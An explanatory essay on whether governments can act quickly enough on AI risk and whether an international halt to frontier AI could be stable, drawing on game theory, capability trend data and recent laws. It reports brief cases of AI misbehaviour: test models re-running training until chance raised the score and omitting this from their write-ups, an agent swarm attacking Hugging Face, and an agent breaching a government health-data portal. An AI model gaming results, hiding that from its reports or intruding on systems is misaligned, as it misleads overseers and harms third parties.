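# Can governments act in time on AI risk, and could a halt to AI development hold?

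## What it would mean to stop AI development, and for the stop to be stable

A halt to AI development would mean that governments stop everyone from making frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) more capable, while people keep using existing systems. Most people who call for a halt fear superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. They think its makers would probably fail to control it, and that humanity might not survive the failure. Others want time to deal with mass unemployment, new weapons or the strain that powerful AI could put on relations between states.

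Many people doubt that governments would act in time, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that legislation "moves very slowly", and that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can grow from an amusing toy into the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He argued for faster action, including mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, but feared that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

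The other doubt is that a halt would not last, because each country would gain by breaking it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government alarmed enough to take the risks seriously would also see economic and military dominance within reach. He therefore expected arms control around superintelligence to be "extremely unstable". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes this passage in order to dispute it. In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, Upadhyaya (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, holds that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, though governments can still steer it.

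In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on whether a halt would hold, while the other two are reasons not to want one. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

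The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, takes nearly the opposite position. Its technical governance team drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states adopted it at once. They conceded that further advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the text as intended for a world whose leaders already recognize the danger.

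Amodei and MIRI are fairly close in their views of current politics. They disagree about whether the political will could emerge and what a willing coalition could achieve. MIRI's *Summary* argues that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, for instance after a near miss or a surge of public feeling. That is true, but many other policies never win support.

### What people mean by stopping

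Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which covers several policies with quite different effects.

| Policy | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building a whole class of systems, such as superintelligence, for good | Everything outside the class, including existing models and specialised tools |
| Halt | Any rise in frontier capabilities | Use of existing systems and, in most versions, safety research and specialised tools |
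| Pause | The same as a halt, until a planned end | The same as a halt, plus preparation for resuming |
| Training cap | Training any one model with more than a set number of calculations | Smaller training runs, the search for better methods, use of existing models |
| Research ban | Work on methods that make general AI stronger or cheaper to train | Use of existing models, and training with known methods |
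| Pacing | Capability gains above a chosen speed | Training and research, at a slower rate |

Hardly anyone proposes a ban that could never be lifted. The tens of thousands of people who signed a statement in late 2025 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developing it would be safe. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions after, among other things, years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They accept that this could take decades.

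A halt with exit conditions that nobody can meet is a permanent ban in practice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety. He thinks waiting carries its own risks, because humanity remains exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "red-lighting" for halting further progress and "green-lighting" for approving the next step once developers have shown that it is safe enough. He would rather have a regime that does both at each new level of capability than a single long pause after which the race resumes as before.

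Anthropic has said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company but is sceptical, arguing that a pause would suit a firm with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while its competitors could not advance. The suspicion may be unfair to Anthropic, but a halt would favour whoever leads when it begins, because existing systems would stay in use and the leader would go on selling the best product. Competitors would have to accept being behind for as long as the halt lasted, and might want something in return.

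A training cap is weaker than a halt because developers could keep improving their models while staying under it. Regulators would limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, used to train a model. A cap is attractive because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The MIRI draft sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a developer training at the cap could match a model that today takes nine times that much computing to train.

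For that reason their draft combines the cap with a ban on certain research. They say such a ban is normally a bad idea but unavoidable here. It would cover new training methods for general AI and more efficient AI chips, but not specialised uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A cap alone would let capability rise through better methods, but it is still needed to stop companies from scaling up the methods they already have.

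Pacing AI development is different from stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. As an example of pacing, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes how Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

The effect of a halt also depends on who stops. A company or country with a lead can use it for safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If an actor drops out of the race altogether, those who remain continue to create the danger. Stability is mostly a question about collective halts, where each party's restraint depends on that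 of the others.

### Equilibrium in two small games

A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists usually call this a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, there are two players, and each either cooperates or defects. In the table below, the first letter in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
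|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **You defect** | T, S | P, P |

The order of the four payoffs determines the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the order for the prisoner's dilemma as T > R > P > S. If those values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, defecting gets you 4 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 when the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and two self-interested players get 2 each, although both could have had 3.

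The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a payoff of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. R is now the highest payoff, and nobody gains by deserting a partner who stays, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium. Hunting hare separately is also an equilibrium, because a hunter whose partner has gone after a hare does best to do the same.

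Which of the two outcomes the hunters reach depends on what each believes about the other. With these numbers, going for the stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will do the same. A hunter who thinks the chances are even expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so takes the hare. The hunters can end up with the worse outcome even if neither is greedy or irrational.

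### Three tests for a stable halt

The question of whether a stable equilibrium exists runs together three tests that a halt could pass or fail separately: existence, arrival and endurance.

A stable halt exists if there is some arrangement in which all the relevant parties have halted and none would gain by being the only one to leave. Skyrms points out that when people try to replace a bad state of affairs with a social contract, both must be equilibria, because people could easily leave the old state if it were not one, and the contract would collapse if it were not. Showing that a stable halt is possible therefore does not rule out a stable race. Whether a stable halt exists also depends on what the parties believe. Carlsmith observes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may race whatever the others do, and may not even prefer a world in which everyone slows down.

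The theory is discouraging about arrival, meaning whether the parties can get from a race to the halt. In the model of cultural change that Skyrms uses, strategies spread when they succeed. A population of hare hunters therefore keeps hunting hare, because the first few to try for a stag do worse than their neighbours. Skyrms says theories of rational choice do no better, because they don't explain how players come to change their minds about one another.

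There are ways around this. When players in Skyrms's models can choose whom to deal with, stag hunters find each other and prosper. Taking turns also helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one hunter moves first and the other can see the move, rational players will both hunt the stag, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the second player exploits the first. MIRI's proposed route to a treaty makes sense for the same reason. It begins with joint commitments and disclosure and only later reaches binding limits, so the parties can watch one another at each step before they risk more. Governments with diplomats and spies are much more complex than the players in Skyrms's models, so his results are more useful as a warning about where the difficulty lies than as a forecast.

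Endurance means that a halt, once reached, survives shocks and the passing of years. In Skyrms's account of the stag hunt, small random errors eventually move a population from hunting hare to hunting stag, but they also move it back, and over the long run the players hunt hare almost all the time. This is probably because, with the numbers above, the stag hunt continues only while confidence stays above 75 per cent, and once confidence has fallen well below that, a small recovery isn't enough to restart the hunt. For a halt, the shocks could be an election, a false alarm about a secret project, or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, which would also change the payoffs.

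Carlsmith doubts that states could sustain a halt for several decades, because many actors could develop AI unsafely, a new leader might pull a country out, and research on algorithms is hard to monitor. He still thinks limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. How long a halt needs to last therefore depends on its purpose. Three years might be enough to complete a specific piece of safety research, but not to solve the alignment problem if that takes thirty years.

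### A stop that holds by itself and a stop under guard

Whether countries could stop AI development depends on which of two kinds of halt is possible. In a self-sustaining halt, each party prefers to stay halted as long as the others do. In a policed halt, each party would gain by leaving if it could do so unnoticed or unpunished, but the risk of detection and penalties keeps it from leaving.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. The essay names verification, which would give them that assurance, as the hard part. So even a halt that holds by itself may require inspectors, so that honest parties can prove they are complying. Under a policed halt, inspectors must catch parties that are trying to cheat, and somebody must be willing to act on what they find. MIRI's draft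 provides for such action, with penalties ranging from sanctions to military strikes as a last resort.

A policed halt can still be an equilibrium, because penalties change the payoffs. Skyrms shows how with the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, and that a player can adopt a "trigger" strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Two trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each. A player who always defects against a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Defecting is now worse than cooperating with a trigger player, and the game has become a stag hunt, in which two trigger players are in equilibrium but so are two players who always defect. If the chance of another round drops below 50 per cent, defecting again gives the higher total, because retaliation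 deters only when a later round is likely enough.

The two kinds can also mix. One country might want the halt to continue while another complies only because it fears being caught, and neither can easily tell the other's motive.

### The parties

The United States and China matter most because most frontier development takes place there, so MIRI's draft puts them at the head of its coalition. The leaders of the few companies that build frontier models increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and are asking governments and rivals for restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government can bind all the companies in its country at once, which is why Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, but no authority has that power over states.

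The makers of chips and chip tools are a point of control over everyone else. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. MIRI builds its proposal around this bottleneck because software is much harder to monitor.

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt worldwide, the next closest developer would pass the level at which they stopped, probably within a couple of years. Trust also becomes harder with each additional party whose restraint is essential. Suppose a stag hunt with the payoffs above needs every hunter, and you are 90 per cent sure that each of the others will stay, independently of the rest. With two partners, you can be 81 per cent sure that both will stay, which is enough to make hunting the stag the better choice. With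 three, your confidence falls to 73 per cent, and hunting the hare is better.

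## How fast AI changes while governments deliberate

By the time a law on frontier AI takes effect, the systems it applies to may be much more capable than the ones that first alarmed lawmakers. The gap depends on how long the law takes and how fast AI improves. Measurements from 2026 give doubling times from three months to more than a year, depending on what the researchers measured.

### The length of tasks

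The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

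Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but more recent models improved faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

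This is faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at around 12 hours. A working week is close to Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast of 40 hours, though METR has since changed its set of tasks.

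The horizon estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the January version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult. The growth rate is more trustworthy. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

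### Compute and training

Hardware is growing more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Capabilities can improve faster than hardware because methods also improve.

Progress in training also seems to have sped up. OpenAI recently published figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code, measured before the later training that turns a model into a product. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it had from 2022 until then. The data come from one company and cover one kind of text, and a sevenfold faster fall in error doesn't mean that useful abilities are growing seven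 times faster. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is levelling off.

### How much AI research AI can do

Amodei thinks AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, the doubling times could shrink further while a law is still in committee. The evidence on this is mixed.

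*TasteVal* (2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The model or person being tested decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so coding skill made no difference. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

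The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models were therefore reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

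Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so these problems probably offered little opportunity for invention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a new training technique. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without internet access. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and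 Sol's omitted it.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their test used a single technique, and both models tested already have successors. Two newer models did not fully match the human technique, even though it was probably in their training data.

The two studies are compatible. Models are now quick at searching for improvements when somebody has defined the target, but they are poor at finding new approaches. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But much of AI research is the kind of search that models do well, so they could speed it up considerably without inventing anything.

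There are signs that this is happening inside the companies. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The study is hard to evaluate from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a legitimate worry, but legislators who rely on the public version have to trust METR's judgement about how fast they need to move.

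In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than it had seemed. Automation might not then set off runaway progress. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and Davidson thinks a chip shortage could still hold progress back later, though it has not done so yet.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, and OpenAI expects overall progress to increase more slowly than the amount of code written and the number of experiments run.

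### What a delay amounts to

If a quantity doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to arrive, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. The table applies this formula to the measurements above, with a six-month doubling time added for comparison.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' efficiency in choosing experiments | 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
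| Length of tasks AI can complete | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| (For comparison) | 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 6-fold |
| Quality of models' final research results | 14.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so a 24-month lag allows 16-fold growth if the doubling time is six months and 256-fold growth if it is three. Small errors in measuring the doubling time therefore produce large errors in estimated growth. The confidence interval for the three-month figure runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, which gives anything from 28-fold to almost 18,000-fold growth over two years.

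These are not forecasts, because the trend in experimental efficiency broke abruptly in December 2025 and could break again in either direction. If the time horizon did keep doubling every 3.6 months, in two years AI would go from doing tasks that take a person a week to doing tasks that take a person about two years. A government that needed only one year to act would face a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one, so acting faster would help a great deal even if no government can keep pace.

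### Why danger doesn't grow in step

Nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every step is the same size, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. A 256-fold rise on a benchmark therefore doesn't make AI 256 times more capable, let alone 256 times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that in METR's data, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

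Danger also depends on what a system tends to do and how well its potential targets can defend themselves, so it could grow more slowly than a benchmark score or much faster. Amodei gives an example of faster growth. During a test in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow only about three- to tenfold in that time, so if Amodei is right, a fairly modest gain in capability could turn a minor incident into a catastrophe.

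### The slower view

Many forecasters expect the largest changes much later. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) answered 2047. If either forecast is right, even a slow legislature would have time for several attempts at legislation.

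However, the panel answered before the acceleration Amodei describes, and the milestone is demanding. An AI could be dangerous well before it surpasses professionals in every such occupation. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Such estimates differ by almost two decades, so a law designed for one date would be badly timed for the other.

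A better argument for the slower view is that AI does worse in real work than on benchmarks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to specify. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best models scored 65 per cent on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. They add that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Newer models did not close the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

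Records from inside OpenAI also suggest that benchmarks overstate the length of task AI can complete in practice. In October 2026, the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On METR's tests, the leading model does about as well on tasks more than ten times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter 80 per cent success rate and calculates that the task lengths derived from benchmark scores are 33 times those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times those observed inside Google.

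A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, they would be only about 18 months behind. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly and the gap is widening, but the OpenAI trend behind this claim covers only June to October. Over a slightly longer period, from March to October, the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent to 35 per cent.

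Whether slow adoption of AI gives governments more time depends on the danger. Mass unemployment would require employers to adopt AI widely, so governments might have years to respond. But a developer could lose control of a model in its own laboratory before any customer had used it, and slow adoption would then give governments no extra time.

### How long one country could wait

How long a country could halt alone before its rivals catch up depends largely on how far behind they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models have been around seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average since 2023. At the current rate, the time horizon doubles about twice in seven months.

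Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. These comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the lead of any company that keeps its best system to itself.

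Followers might also slow down once the leader stopped giving them new work to copy. But a country that halted alone would probably have only months before a rival caught up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A seven-month lead would not provide that much time, even if the leader used all of it for safety.

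## How fast national governments act

The European Union took more than four years to impose its first duties on frontier AI developers, and California took almost two. But in June 2026, the US government got two of the world's strongest models taken offline in a single evening. So governments can act quickly on AI, at least briefly. Whether they could stop the development of more powerful systems in time depends on what causes the delays and how much of the work they could do in advance.

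### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and his co-editors made the term familiar with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). According to the book, technology changes faster than it used to, while laws are written for a fairly static world and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising them. The gap could therefore widen even if AI progressed at a steady rate.

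The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could control it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, the economy depends on the technology, and control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

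These ideas call for different solutions. If governments are merely slow, faster procedures will help. But if Collingridge is right, a faster legislature may just pass a law about the wrong problem, such as dust, sooner. He advised giving up on better forecasting and preferring decisions whose mistakes would show up early and be easy to reverse.

Amodei uses the dilemma to explain Anthropic's past caution. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. It therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, hoping this information would later help legislators write better-targeted rules. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. The dilemma is worse for people who fear superintelligence, because if the first unmistakable harm is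 that humans lose control of AI, controlling it afterward would be impossible rather than just difficult.

### Where the time goes

Policy lag is the time a government takes to recognise a danger, agree to act, draft a rule, adopt it, bring it into force and enforce it.

Governments are slow to recognize AI risks partly because companies hold the evidence. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding Medicare data, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Governments may not recognize a risk even when the evidence is good. In mid-September, while people in the AI industry were warning of the danger, President Trump called it a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

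Governments take longest to agree when many people can block a decision. A US bill needs the approval of the House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Lobbyists trying to stop a bill need to win at only one of these points. In 2025, technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a campaign fund opposed to strict state regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill.

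Legislatures often lack the expertise needed to draft a law, and its subject can change while they write it. They then have to fit its passage into the parliamentary calendar. After that, companies get a grace period to prepare, and enforcement may have to wait for technical standards, staff and money. In the United States, a new agency rule also normally goes through public comment, and opponents can challenge it in court. A ban on AI research like the one MIRI proposes would face an extra obstacle there, because the First Amendment leaves the government little room to forbid publication in advance.

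A government can do much of this work before it has agreed to act, but it rarely does. It can write the rule, train the inspectors and fund the agency while politicians are still arguing.

### The legislative route

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and had no rules for general-purpose models, which interested few people at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. A year later, France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the chapter by arguing that developers of these models should regulate themselves. The law won final approval in May 2024 and came into force that August.

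The EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, 51 months after the Act was proposed, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. That was 44 months after ChatGPT's release, which is a fairer starting point because few legislators had seen the need for such rules before then.

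In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Some of the law's central provisions would then take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

California was faster, although it needed two attempts. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in risky settings. Wiener's narrower SB 53 became law exactly a year later and took effect in January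 2026, 23 months after he introduced the first bill. If the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 3.6 months over that period, it would have grown more than 80-fold.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December, after lawmakers had agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

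| Law | Final approval | First duties on frontier developers | Wait | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | May 2024 | August 2025 | 14 months | Document their models; for the largest, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
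| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 5 months | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become. The EU's comes closest, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. But this power doesn't extend to training, so the developer could keep improving the model in its home country.

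A federal bill could also undo the states' progress. The bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks but override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call.

### The executive route

The executive branch can skip most of these steps. The American alarm in 2026 began in April, when Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos Preview was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, although it had spent its first year undoing the previous administration's safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. One of those measures was President Biden's executive order of October 2023,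 which Trump was able to rescind within hours of taking office because a president can undo an executive order as quickly as issue one.

Trump signed a new order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June, within about two months of Anthropic's announcement. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's cyber defences and 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order bound only the agencies and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order provided no new money and did not define the models it covered.

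Ten days later the government sent Anthropic a much more forceful export-control directive, which barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

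| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Days since the order | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | 0 | Federal agencies |
| 12 June | Export controls on two models | 10 | Anthropic |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls | 28 | Nobody |
| 1 August | Completed the testing framework | 60 | Nobody, as participation is voluntary |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | 119 | The signatories, but only morally |

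The June directive is the best evidence that a government can stop something in AI at once, but it also shows how badly an improvised stop can go. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the cause was a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. If it was right, though, the government withdrew a model available to hundreds of millions of people because of an ability that other public models still had.

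Some observers doubted that safety was the motive at all. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration might be punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of AI. The directive controlled only who could use the models, so Anthropic could train better ones throughout the 19 days.

The pressure spread to other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that at the administration's urging it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Critics on the right and the left concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation argued this in *What Should Be Done* (2026), as did the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

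The legal basis for such a system is weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says the administration would need an existing or new statute to license models, and expects courts to obstruct any attempt without one. Companies may go along anyway. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order has no penalties for refusing to take part, but that a developer that refuses could lose government contracts. A system that relies on companies not wanting to annoy the government works only until one of them decides that a halt would hurt it more than a dispute with the government would.

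Officials finished the testing framework on time, but the main companies still hadn't seen it on the day of the White House briefing a few days later, Semafor reported. The government didn't publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Under one reported provision, the developer's own staff would have only limited access to a model while the government examined it. This would matter for a halt because AI can speed up AI research when companies use their unreleased models internally, and most proposals don't address that use.

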